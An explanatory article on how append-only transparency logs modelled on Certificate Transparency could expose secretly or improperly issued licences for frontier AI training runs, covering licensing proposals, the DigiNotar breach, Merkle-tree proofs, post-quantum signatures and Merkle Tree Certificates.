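# Append-only transparency logs for detecting improperly issued AI training licences

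## What is a frontier AI training licence, and how could one be issued improperly?

A transparency log is a public list that anyone can read and add to under set rules, but nobody can change or remove an entry without leaving evidence. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which has recorded the certificates that identify websites since the 2010s. It exists because issuers sometimes grant certificates they should not. Some proposals for governing advanced AI would require developers to hold a government licence before starting a very large training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. A national authority could likewise grant a licence secretly, carelessly or under political pressure, and a public log might expose it. Nobody appears to have published a design for such a log, so any account of one has to be based on experience with website certificates.

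A training licence here means a permission, granted and signed by a national authority (the issuer), to carry out one AI training run above a set size. Regulators usually measure size in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations that a run uses. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), a study of how governments could use computing power to regulate AI, describes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny. That is about five times what GPT-4 used, on Belfield's figures. Governments use the threshold as a stand-in for what a model can do because they often learn that only after training, when someone could already have stolen or misused the model.

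Belfield sketches a gradual route to licensing. Companies would first notify the government of a planned training run. Later they would submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as the builders of nuclear power plants do. Eventually regulators might have to approve each run in advance, as they already do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. There is no official template for such a licence. To be useful, it would have to name the developer, the data centre, the maximum amount of computing and the permitted dates.

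The natural place to check a licence is the data centre. Developers can write code anywhere, but a frontier run (one among the largest yet attempted) needs a huge number of scarce chips and a great deal of electricity. The cloud operator, the company or body that runs the data centre, allocates both and can refuse a run before it begins, whereas an inspector who arrives afterwards cannot. Belfield would also give operators a reason to check by letting regulators halt runs that break the rules and impose sanctions on the data centre as well as the developer.

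This arrangement has two weak points. First, the largest AI developers own data centres and would be checking their own licences, which is a weak safeguard, so an outside auditor would have to repeat the check. Second, if developers learn to spread a frontier run over many small sites, no single operator may see a run large enough to need a licence. Belfield concedes that advances in distributed training would weaken the whole approach.

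### Who requires licences, and who wants them

As of December 2026, no country appears to require a licence to train an AI model. The United States is the least clear case. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the Trump administration's framework for AI models as a "de facto" licensing system. When Conner wrote in October, the administration had not published the framework and it was unclear which models it covers. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm whether it applies to training.

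AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the statutes in California, New York and Illinois as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York has also begun to register large developers. According to AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026), companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register by January 1, publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Registration identifies developers to the state but does not require them to get permission for a particular training run.

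China has an approval process for transferring AI technology abroad, which happens after training is over. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax completed a registration process in October for releasing models openly and licensing them for use overseas. Beijing's draft export controls, announced days earlier, would cover 23 AI-related technologies. The European Union's AI Act uses training compute to pick out models for closer scrutiny, as Belfield notes, but it doesn't require a permit to begin training.

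Two proposals in the US Congress go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft Senate bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, which it could do without issuing licences. The Ban Superintelligence Act, a House bill that Congress has not passed, is much closer to a licensing system. According to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue credentials to labs working on "advanced" AI. Its secretary would decide what counts as advanced, could move the threshold as the technology changes, and would have complete access to the labs' data centres. The worst offenders could face 20 years in prison.

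Internationally, the clearest request for licences came from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI and spoke to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this was the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio asked for frontier AI to be licensed in the way that medicine, aviation and nuclear energy are. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system is "safe to train and safe to deploy", which puts a check before the training run as well as before release. He did not specify in the speech who would issue the licences, or whether a licence would attach to a company, a model or a single run.

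Two other appeals from the same autumn do not call for licensing, though they are easy to mistake for appeals that do. On 21 September, a group of national leaders published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks for mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluation, shared reporting of serious incidents, and consideration of whether to create an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 21 countries and the European Commission supported the statement by the next day. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed.

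UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the other appeal in November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados. He wants member states to develop a common framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The contents listed in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) include common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency, and independent evaluation and oversight, but not licences. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Security Council the next day that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because society held their makers to account. Bengio had named the same three industries, all of which require licences, but Guterres cited them only as examples of accountability.

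The training licence is still a proposal with a few prominent backers. For the rest of the argument, we assume that some group of countries adopts it.

### What a signature proves

A data centre that receives a licence has to know that the document is genuine. The usual tool for this is a digital signature, which depends on hashes.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one digit in a licence's permitted amount of computing gives a hash that looks nothing like the old one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can stand in for the whole document.

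To sign documents, an issuer generates two linked numbers called keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a licence, it computes the licence's hash and combines that with the private key, and the result is the signature. Anyone can then run a check that needs no secrets:

Verify(public key, licence, signature) → yes or no

A "yes" means that someone who could use the private key signed exactly this text. If anyone has since changed the licence, even by a comma, the answer is "no". In this respect a digital signature is much better than an ink one, which a forger can copy from one page to another.

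A certificate is a signed document that ties a public key to a name. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that links the server's key to the bank's web address. The browser comes with a list of authorities that its maker trusts, and it accepts the certificate if one of them signed it. Any authority on the list can generally vouch for any website, so a bank that chooses its own authority carefully can still be at risk from a careless one it has never dealt with.

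Training licences would work in much the same way if countries agreed to honour one another's. The issuer would take the place of the certificate authority, and the cloud operator would take the place of the browser, with a list of every participating issuer's public keys. Like the browser, the operator would accept a licence from any issuer on its list, so the system would be only as reliable as the worst issuer.

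### The secret licence

Suppose Country A and Country B both belong to such an agreement. Company X, based in Country A, wants to carry out a training run that the agreed rules do not allow. Country A's issuer signs a licence for it anyway and tells no one. The licence names a data centre in Country B, where Company X has rented the chips.

The operator in Country B checks the licence properly. It looks up Country A's public key and finds that the signature is valid. The company, the site, the dates and the amount of computing all match the order, so the run begins. Only the issuer, Company X and the operator know that the licence exists. Country B's own regulator doesn't know, and it has no particular reason to ask about the frontier training run under way on its territory.

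An improper licence has a valid signature but was granted outside the rules. This could happen in three different ways.

One way a licence can be issued improperly is through theft or forgery. An intruder might copy Country A's private key, or break into the computer that uses the key and make it sign anything they want. A forger might instead add a false key to the operators' list under Country A's name. In each case, the issuer never decided to grant the licence and may have no record of it.

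A licence can also be issued improperly through carelessness. The issuer's staff receive an application, skip the safety case or misread the size of the training run, and sign. They know about the licence and believe it was issued properly.

The last is capture. The issuer's officials know that the run breaks the rules, but they sign because a minister pressured them, the company paid them, or their government wants to be the first to have the model. They deliberately hide the licence, although they are the people best placed to report it.

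A signature check takes a public key, a licence and a signature, none of which contains information about how the decision to issue the licence was made. The signature will pass whether it came from an honest official after a six-month review, a careless official after six minutes, an official who took a bribe, or an intruder using the official's computer. Stronger cryptography might make theft harder, but it can't stop careless or bribed officials from issuing licences improperly, because they use the right key in the normal way.

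Telephoning the issuer to check the licence would not help the operator much either. The call could expose a theft if the issuer keeps good records and finds no such licence. But a careless issuer would confirm the licence in good faith and a captured one in bad faith, so either would falsely reassure the operator.

### DigiNotar

Improper issuance has already happened with web certificates. DigiNotar was a small Dutch certificate authority that the major browsers trusted. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into its network and used its systems to sign false certificates. Fox-IT, the Dutch security firm that investigated, counted at least 531. On 10 July the intruder obtained one that covered Google's sites, including Gmail. Google had not requested it and had no dealings with DigiNotar.

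Whoever held that certificate could pose as Google to anyone whose internet traffic they could redirect. Fox-IT found that they had done this to users at around 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. The victims' browsers checked the signature, found it valid and showed the usual sign of a secure connection.

DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July. It revoked the false certificates it could find, but missed the Google one, and did not tell the public. Because of what the intruder had done to its records, the company could not list everything its own keys had signed, so even an honest search of its files could not have confirmed that it had found every false certificate.

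The certificate was discovered in late August, almost by luck. Google's Chrome browser had a special rule for Google's own sites, accepting certificates for them only from a short list of authorities that did not include DigiNotar. A Gmail user in Iran saw the resulting warning and asked about it on a Google help forum. By then the certificate had existed for about seven weeks. Browser makers soon stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether. The Dutch government, which had relied on DigiNotar for some of its own websites, took control of its operations, and the company went bankrupt in September.

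In the licence example, DigiNotar corresponds to Country A's issuer and the browsers to the cloud operator. An intruder misused DigiNotar's signing keys to issue the false certificate. Poor security let the intruder in, and the company's silence made the damage worse. Google's staff would have recognised the certificate as false on sight, but they had no way to see it for seven weeks.

Two Google engineers, Ben Laurie and Adam Langley, proposed a remedy within months, and it grew into Certificate Transparency. Applied to AI training, this approach would have cloud operators accept only licences recorded in a public log. The log's keeper could prove what it contained and could not remove entries without being detected. Country A's issuer could still sign any licence, and the signature would still be valid, but the operator in Country B would refuse Company X until the licence appeared in the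 log, where Country B's regulator, rival governments and journalists could read it. The log would not judge whether the licence was proper, but it would prevent Company X from using the licence while it remained secret.

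## How does an append-only log prove what it contains?

Refusing unlogged licences only helps if nobody can secretly edit the log afterwards. Otherwise a captured issuer could publish Company X's licence just long enough for the data centre's operator in Country B to see it, then pressure the log's operator to delete the entry before a regulator looked. Whoever runs an ordinary database can overwrite a row without leaving a trace. Certificate Transparency instead uses a Merkle tree, devised by Ralph Merkle in the 1970s, which reduces the whole log to a single hash that changes if any entry changes.

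*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, sets out the rules for building an append-only log. They wrote these rules for web certificates but note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data, so the example here uses training licences.

### From eight licences to one hash

Suppose the log holds eight licences, numbered in the order they arrived. Its keeper hashes each one to get h1 to h8, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. For example, h1 and h2 produce h1–2, which covers licences 1 and 2. Hashing the four results in pairs gives h1–4 and h5–8, and hashing those two together gives a single hash called the root.

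```
                     root
               /              \
           h1–4                h5–8
          /    \              /    \
      h1–2      h3–4      h5–6      h7–8
      /  \      /  \      /  \      /  \
    h1   h2   h3   h4   h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Two formulas cover every step. The symbol || means "followed by", and 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values zero and one:

Hash of an entry = HASH(0x00 || entry)

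Hash of a pair = HASH(0x01 || left hash || right hash)

The different first bytes stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. Without them, h3–4 would be the hash of the 64 bytes formed by h3 followed by h4. Somebody could present those 64 bytes as a "licence", and h3–4 would be its correct hash, although no issuer ever submitted it. The same root would then fit two different lists, one of eight licences and one of four 64-byte strings. Checking the signed count of entries would reveal this simple version of the attack, but the prefixes remove the ambiguity itself by adding one byte to each hash's input.

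The number of entries in a real log is rarely a power of two, so the list is split with the largest power of two smaller than the total on the left. Six licences split into four and two, and the root is HASH(0x01 || h1–4 || h5–6). Because of this rule, once a block of two, four or eight entries is full, its hash stays the same however long the log becomes.

Finally, the keeper signs the root together with the number of entries and the time to produce the tree head. Without the signature, the tree head takes up about 50 bytes, and it fixes the content and order of every entry in the log.

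Certificate Transparency Version 2.0 requires a log's keeper to sign a fresh tree head at regular intervals, even if nothing new has arrived. This would matter more for licences than for web certificates, because weeks might pass between frontier training runs, and readers have to be able to tell a log with no new entries from an out-of-date tree head. The rules also limit how often the keeper may sign, because a keeper who made a unique tree head for every visitor could use them to track visitors.

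### Proving that licence 3 is there

Say that Company X's licence is the third entry. The cloud operator in Country B has the licence and a current tree head, and wants to know whether the one is in the other. The inclusion proof consists of three hashes: h4, h1–2 and h5–8. The operator does the rest:

1. Hash the licence, with the 0x00 prefix, to get h3.
2. Join h3 and h4 and hash them to get h3–4.
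3. Join h1–2 and h3–4 and hash them to get h1–4.
4. Join h1–4 and h5–8 and hash them to get the root.

The licence's position and the size of the log determine which hash goes on the left at each step. If the final hash matches the root in the tree head, the licence is in the log. The operator does not need to see the other seven licences.

A keeper can't fake this. Suppose a different document is really in third place. The last step must produce the signed root, and the only pair of hashes the keeper knows that does so is h1–4 and h5–8. Another pair with the same result would be a collision, which a good hash function makes infeasible to find. Step 3 must therefore produce h1–4 and, by the same reasoning, step 2 must produce h3–4 and step 1 must produce h3. But h3 is the hash of the other document, so the keeper would need a collision for Company X's licence to have the same hash.

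A log keeper could put a licence in the tree but leave it out of the list that the public downloads. Anyone can detect this by hashing the downloaded list and comparing the result with the signed root, which won't match if an entry is missing or changed.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds just one level. For a log of *n* entries that comes to about log<sub>2</sub>(*n*) hashes, each 32 bytes long if the log uses SHA-256:

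| Entries in the log | Most hashes in an inclusion proof | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 1,000 | 10 | 320 bytes |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 1,000,000,000 | 30 | 960 bytes |

Some proofs are shorter. In the log of six, for instance, licence 5 needs only h6 and h1–4.

Web certificate logs need short proofs because they hold enormous numbers of certificates. A licence log probably wouldn't need them, since there might be only a few hundred frontier runs a year, and a cloud operator could download every licence ever granted and hash them all in a moment. The Merkle tree would still be useful because it lets the operator check one licence without having the text of the others, some of which may be confidential.

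### Proving that the log has only grown

Country B's regulator last checked the log when it held six licences, and kept the tree head from that day. The log now holds eight. The regulator wants to know whether the first six are still there, unchanged and in the same order.

The keeper sends a consistency proof, which in this case also has three hashes: h5–6, h7–8 and h1–4. The regulator uses them to rebuild both roots:

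Old root = HASH(0x01 || h1–4 || h5–6)

New root = HASH(0x01 || h1–4 || HASH(0x01 || h5–6 || h7–8))

The first result should match the saved tree head and the second should match today's. If both do, the new log begins with the same six licences as the old one, because both calculations used the same h1–4 and h5–6. The regulator has confirmed this without rereading those licences. It still has to read licences 7 and 8 to learn what they permit, since the proof supplies only their joint hash.

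Consistency proofs grow as slowly as inclusion proofs. Laurie and colleagues give an upper limit of one hash more than the number of levels in the tree, so a log of a million entries needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. Some proofs are much shorter. Going from four licences to eight takes only one hash, h5–8, because h1–4 was the old root.

Suppose the keeper tampers with licence 2 after the regulator's first visit, perhaps raising the amount of computing it permits. The change alters h2, and therefore h1–2, h1–4 and the root, but none of the other eleven hashes. The regulator needs the old h1–4 to rebuild the old root and the new h1–4 to rebuild the new root. The keeper's proof can contain only one value for h1–4, so one of the two checks will fail.

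Deleting licence 2 changes more of the tree. Every later licence moves up a place, so licence 1 now pairs with 3, 4 with 5, and 6 with 7, while 8 has no partner, and all the pair hashes change. The count also falls from eight to seven, which should never happen in a log that can only grow. The keeper could add another licence to restore the count, but the root would still be wrong.

Readers can detect tampering only if they can compare the current tree head with an older one that somebody saved. If every reader asks only for the latest tree head, the keeper can rebuild the tree without licence 2, sign the new root and hand out inclusion proofs that all check correctly.

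### What could break the proofs

The arguments above assume that nobody can find collisions in the hash function. If a captured issuer could, it would write two licences with the same hash, one for a modest training run and one for an enormous one. It would log the modest licence and give the other to the cloud operator. The same inclusion proof would work for both licences, and so would the same signature, because the issuer signs the hash.

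In 2008 Alexander Sotirov, Marc Stevens and colleagues used a hash collision to forge a web certificate. They prepared two certificates with the same hash under MD5, an older function that was already known to be weak but that some certificate authorities still used. They persuaded an authority to sign the harmless one, then moved its signature to the other, which let them issue certificates for any website. A brute-force search for a collision in SHA-256 would take about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, which is far beyond any computer.

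The second assumption is that nobody can forge the keeper's signature. A forger who could do so wouldn't need any collisions. They could build a private tree containing Company X's secret licence, sign its root in the keeper's name and give the operator an inclusion proof that passes verification. They could also forge a logging promise, the keeper's signed undertaking to add an entry soon. The public log would be unchanged, and its honest keeper would appear to be at fault.

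### Choosing signatures for a log that has to last

The assumption about signatures looks much shakier than the other one in December 2026. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), the original specification for web logs, allowed only elliptic-curve signatures using a curve called P-256 and signatures using RSA, an older scheme, with keys of at least 2,048 bits. A sufficiently large quantum computer would break both. NIST, the US standards agency, has therefore standardised "post-quantum" replacements. The main one for signatures is ML-DSA, whose security depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

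On 30 November Anthropic published a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice that ML-DSA uses, but the attack is not practical. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by cryptographers who had seen the work in advance, estimates that using it against even the smallest version of ML-DSA would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations. Older attacks need fewer operations and are still far from practical. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the new attack's advantage appears only when one of the lattice's parameters is extremely large, whereas the standards fix it at 1,024 or less. CIRG expects the attack to improve, but nobody yet knows whether it will become effective at the sizes in use. On 3 December NIST (2026) said that it had assessed the research and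 remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and it told organisations to move to them faster.

The older schemes have more serious problems, though the details are secret. On 2 December, the US government bodies ONCD, NSA, and CISA said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed three days later that their models had found the weaknesses. They said these were unrelated to the lattice papers and no danger to NIST's post-quantum standards, but didn't name the schemes affected.

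The elliptic curve P-256 is under suspicion. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, points out that the National Security Agency asked organisations to look for curves of that size while still accepting RSA and a larger curve, P-384, as stopgaps. He concludes that the smaller curves are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already preferred the same alternatives. But the day after the advisory, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*, reports that Google did not explain why it singled out P-256.

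This evidence is circumstantial, and Google's deadline applies to certificate authorities' keys, not logs' keys. Still, starting a new log on P-256 now would be unreasonable.

A replacement signature scheme may itself need replacing during the life of the log. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) recalls that the agency urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves in 2005, then told those who hadn't moved by 2015 not to spend much on it, because quantum-resistant schemes were coming. NIST finished the first of those in 2024. The operators of a licence log that followed the 2005 advice would now be looking for a new signature scheme.

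The log's keeper can change the type of signature without re-signing every licence. The latest root fixes all the earlier entries, so one new signature on it protects the whole history, provided the keeper adds it before anyone can forge the old signatures. After that, a forger could still produce a false tree head dated 2027, but it wouldn't be consistent with the root under the new signature.

In Version 2.0, a log's key, hash function and signature scheme are fixed when it starts, so changing any of them requires closing the log and opening another. The keeper stops taking entries, waits until the last ones are in the tree, and publishes a final tree head. Users then store that tree head as a known value, and the keeper can destroy the old private key. The closed log stays online until its certificates have expired or appear in other logs, which takes months for web certificates. A closed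 licence log would need to stay readable for much longer, because a model may remain in use for years after its training licence has expired. The new log could link the two records by including the old log's final tree head as its first entry.

Every cloud operator would also have to remove the old log's key, because, as Hurst warns, adding a new trusted key does not protect anyone who continues to trust the old one. An operator that forgot would go on accepting forgeries. Such a change can be a large job on the web, where Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, found that about one in four unexpired certificates was issued under an authority with a P-256 key. It would be far easier for a licensing system with a few dozen issuers and a limited number of large data centres, if the system practised the switch beforehand.

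CIRG advises new adopters to choose the highest security level they can support, combine schemes based on different mathematics, and make each scheme quick to replace. For a licence log, one sensible combination would be ML-DSA with SLH-DSA, another of NIST's 2024 standards. SLH-DSA builds its signatures entirely from hash functions, which the log already relies on. Its signatures are large, at roughly 8 to 50 kilobytes, but that hardly matters for a log that signs a few tree heads a day. Operators would have to require both signatures, because if they accepted either one, a forger would only need to break the weaker scheme.

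### True entries, missing entries and second copies

A Merkle tree works on whatever bytes the keeper puts in. If Country A's issuer writes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on a licence for a run of 10<sup>27</sup>, the log will preserve the false figure, and the inclusion proof will verify just as it would for an accurate licence. Someone who knows about AI training has to read the entry and object to it.

An append-only log also has no short way to prove that an entry is absent. It stores entries in order of arrival, so a regulator who wants to know whether anyone has licensed a training run in Country B has to read the whole log. This is tedious but manageable with a few thousand licences.

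A dishonest keeper can do better than tampering by maintaining two trees. The keeper shows the operator in Country B a tree whose third entry is Company X's licence, and shows everyone else a tree with a harmless licence in that position. Both trees have eight entries and a properly signed root, and both can grow for years with valid consistency proofs, so no calculation on one tree alone can reveal that the other exists.

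Users can expose a split view, in which a log shows different contents to different users, by comparing the Merkle tree roots they receive. In 2013 Laurie and colleagues wrote that Merkle trees therefore avoid the need to trust logs blindly, but their specification gave users no way to compare roots. In version 2.0, they wrote that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party until such a method is in place.

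## How would a licence be logged, and what would a cloud operator check?

A Merkle tree can prove that Company X's licence is in a log, but this only helps if the cloud operator requires the proof before starting the run. Web browsers mostly don't require one. They accept a certificate that carries a log keeper's signed promise to add it soon, and a dishonest keeper can break that promise. A newer design, which Google is testing with the internet company Cloudflare, includes the proof in the certificate. Training licences could use either design, but accepting a promise would let a run begin before anyone outside has seen its licence.

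### Signing first and logging later

In Certificate Transparency, the organisation that issues a certificate is usually not the one that keeps the log. The process has six steps:

1. A website asks a certificate authority for a certificate.
2. The authority checks the request and prepares a "precertificate", which contains everything that the final certificate will.
3. The authority sends the precertificate to two or more logs.
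4. Each log's keeper immediately sends back a logging promise.
5. The authority puts the promises inside the certificate, signs it and gives it to the website.
6. A visitor's browser checks the signature and the promises, then opens the connection.

After step 4, the keepers must add the entry to their Merkle trees within the maximum merge delay, which Chrome capped at 24 hours in 2023. Without this deadline, a keeper who had left out a certificate could always claim that it would be added later.

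A promise contains very little data. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*, a guide from a non-profit certificate authority that also runs logs, includes a real one from July 2026. It has a version number, the log's identifier, the time in milliseconds, a short field for extensions and a signature of about 70 bytes. It contains no hashes from the tree, so it gives a browser no information about what the log holds.

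Browsers insist on promises because, as *How will Certificate Transparency Logs be Audited in Practice?* (2018) points out, an authority could otherwise leave its bad certificates out of the logs. They accept promises rather than proofs because promises are faster. *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023), a blog post in Educated Guesswork by the internet security engineer Eric Rescorla, explains that if a log published one tree a day and authorities waited for the proofs, a website would wait 12 hours on average for its certificate, and up to 24. Authorities normally issue certificates within seconds, and a day's wait would be an emergency for a busy site whose certificate has just expired.

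Promises also made the system easier to introduce. They are included in the certificate, so websites didn't have to change anything. Google needed adoption to be easy because it couldn't threaten to make Chrome reject unlogged certificates until so few remained that rejecting them wouldn't break much of the web.

### Rescorla's objection

Suppose training licences worked this way. Country A's issuer signs the secret licence for Company X, and two friendly log keepers sign promises to add it to their logs but never do. The operator in Country B finds a valid signature and two valid promises, and starts the run. The licence isn't in any log, so nobody else can read it.

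This is Rescorla's objection to promises. Under Chrome's rules when he wrote, a certificate valid for up to 180 days needed promises from two logs and one valid for longer needed three, so an attacker would need a dishonest authority and two or three dishonest log keepers. Requiring a real proof for older certificates would not help, because the attackers choose the date on the certificate and can always make it look new. *WGLC comments on draft-ietf-trans-6962-bis-24* had made the same objection within the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, while an IETF working group was revising the specification.

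Rescorla concludes that a promise amounts to a countersignature, by which a second organisation confirms that it has seen the certificate. If browsers rely on that alone, the keepers could sign certificates and publish them as a plain list. The Merkle tree would be unnecessary work, or at best preparation for browsers that check proofs in future. The tree also makes logs fragile, because a keeper has to meet tight deadlines and nobody can correct the structure afterwards. In August 2023 a flipped bit in one entry forced DigiCert, a large certificate authority, to retire a log. That November an outage at Cloudflare left thousands of certificates out of its log past the deadline.

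Emily Stark, an engineer on Chrome, replied that Chrome does check some promises. For a small proportion of connections, it queries Google about whether the promise is known, without revealing exactly which promise it is checking. If Google should have seen the certificate but hasn't, Chrome sends it to Google. For users who choose stronger protection, Chrome sends Google the sampled certificates directly. Ryan Hurst, who had worked on security at Google, added that Chrome vets log keepers mainly to keep the whole system healthy. He thought these checks had allowed Google to drop an earlier rule that one of the promises must come from its own log.

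Rescorla revised his post to include the replies, but did not withdraw his objection. Chrome discovers a log's broken promise only after the user has accepted the certificate. An attacker who rarely uses a false certificate may escape the sample, and one who controls the victim's connection may be able to block the report. The checks also depend on Google, which has to see every certificate.

Browsers can't simply ask each log for a proof, because the request would tell the log's keeper which website the user is visiting. A year earlier, Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues, including Stark, had surveyed the ways of checking promises in *SoK* (2022). According to Rescorla, no attempt to solve the problem had really worked.

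Chrome's sampling is a reasonable defence for the web, where an attacker usually wants to use a false certificate against many people. A secret training licence would need to be used only once, with one operator, so sampling would probably miss it. If it were found later, the model might already exist.

### Certifying by logging

*Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order, putting logging before signing. This IETF draft, whose authors work at Google, Apple, Cloudflare and the security firm Geomys, has each certificate authority keep its own log, which nobody else can add to. To issue a certificate, the authority adds an entry to its log and then signs the new tree head. With that one signature, it states that it issued every entry in the tree.

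The authority then sends the log's new state to outside parties. They check that entries have only been added to the log since they last saw it, and add their own signatures. Some of them are mirrors, which also keep a public copy of the entries. The finished certificate consists of the website's details, an inclusion proof and the signatures. An authority can't give the website a certificate it hasn't logged, because the inclusion proof comes from the log.

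The main reason for doing this on the web is to save space. A conventional signature can be as short as 64 bytes, while the smallest version of ML-DSA, the post-quantum scheme, needs 2,420. With ML-DSA, an authority's signature and two promises would take 7,260 bytes per certificate. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), the next version of the draft, estimates that an inclusion proof for a group of 4.4 million certificates takes 23 hashes, or 736 bytes. A browser that has already downloaded the hash for that group doesn't need any signatures with the certificate. Other browsers get a longer version that includes them.

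The design also removes most of the delay that led to the use of promises instead of proofs, so a website can get a proof almost as quickly as it used to get a promise. If a very large authority signed its log every two seconds, each round would cover about 2,500 new certificates, and a proof within that group would take 12 hashes. The authority still has to wait for the outside signatures, but one request covers the whole batch.

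Rescorla remarked in 2023 that an early version of the proposal had the same trust architecture as the existing web, and he was right that browsers would still rely on a chosen set of organisations. If an authority colludes with every outside party whose signature the browser requires, they can sign a private tree, so the number of required signatures matters a great deal. DeBlasio (2026), in *Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like*, a message from Chrome's team, says that Chrome plans to require signatures from the authority and one mirror run by a different organisation. A dishonest authority would then need only one dishonest mirror, whereas an attacker under the older rules needed at least two dishonest logs. Ivezic (2026), in *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI*, reports that Apple will require three signatures and limit certificates to seven days.

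The new design removes the period in which an unpublished certificate is valid. A certificate lost in a keeper's queue would work normally under the older design, but under the new one the loss leaves the website without a certificate, and its operator will complain.

### How far the web has got

Chrome is still testing Merkle Tree Certificates, the first of three phases that Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) set out in February. Chrome and Cloudflare are trying the certificates on real traffic, with an ordinary certificate behind each connection in case something fails. In the first quarter of 2027, Google intends to invite organisations that run established transparency logs to help start public use. Other certificate authorities would follow in the third quarter.

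Clements (2026) later announced, in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*, a test programme that would open to applicants in July and use the same signature rules that Chrome will use in production. The Shanghai certificate authority TrustAsia applied on 24 July and Geomys a week later, according to *Quantum Security & PQC*. In September, Cloudflare announced in *Building a post-quantum certificate authority with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) that it would become an authority itself. It has applied to four of the programmes that decide which authorities browsers and other software trust, Zorz (2026) reports in *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*. Cloudflare aims to be ready by the end of March 2027, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (4 December 2026). Let's Encrypt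 (2026) has more than €1 million from the Sovereign Tech Agency to build its own version by the end of 2027.

The specification isn't a standard yet. Benjamin, in *Merkle Tree Certificates (a.k.a. Photosynthesis)*, was still inviting people to join a new mailing list about it in August 2025. The IETF working group's page, *PKI, Logs, And Tree Signatures (plants)*, lists version 08, dated 1 November 2026, as a working-group document, which can still change. Anyone drafting a licensing agreement now could borrow the idea, but writing the current file format into a treaty would be unwise.

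### Why licences can wait for the proof

A licence log would cover a few hundred frontier runs a year, whereas web authorities were issuing about 444,000 certificates an hour in June 2025. Developers plan these runs months ahead, and each lasts for weeks. If an issuer published one tree head a day, the average wait of 12 hours would add less than 1% to a 60-day project, or nothing if the developer applied before the chips were available.

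Delay could be expensive in the middle of a training run. Suppose Company X has rented 50,000 chips at $2 an hour each and needs a new licence because a fault has forced it to move to another building. Every 12 hours of waiting would cost $1.2 million. To shorten the wait, the issuer could sign a new tree head as soon as it granted the licence, rather than once a day, and the outside parties could respond within minutes.

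Licences should use inclusion proofs from the start. A reasonable compromise would be for the operator to accept a promise to log the licence and demand the proof a day later. This would work much better for licences than for websites, because the operator has no browsing habits to protect and is still running the job the next day. It could then stop a run whose licence never appeared in the log, so a secret run would last about 24 hours. But the only benefit is that an honest run starts a day sooner, and a developer can achieve that by applying a day earlier.

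The slower pace even allows a waiting period, which the web can't offer. The rules could require a licence to be public for a fixed time, say 14 days, before the run begins. Rival governments and researchers could then object before any training took place. If a promise to log the licence later were enough to start the run, they could object only after it had started. An agreement might shorten the wait for a licence that only moves an existing run to a new site.

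Rescorla's complaint about the tree mostly stops applying once operators check the proofs, because the tree then serves its intended purpose. The fragility also matters less, because an issuer that adds one entry a day can compare several copies of that entry before signing. This is much harder for a log that takes in thousands of certificates a minute.

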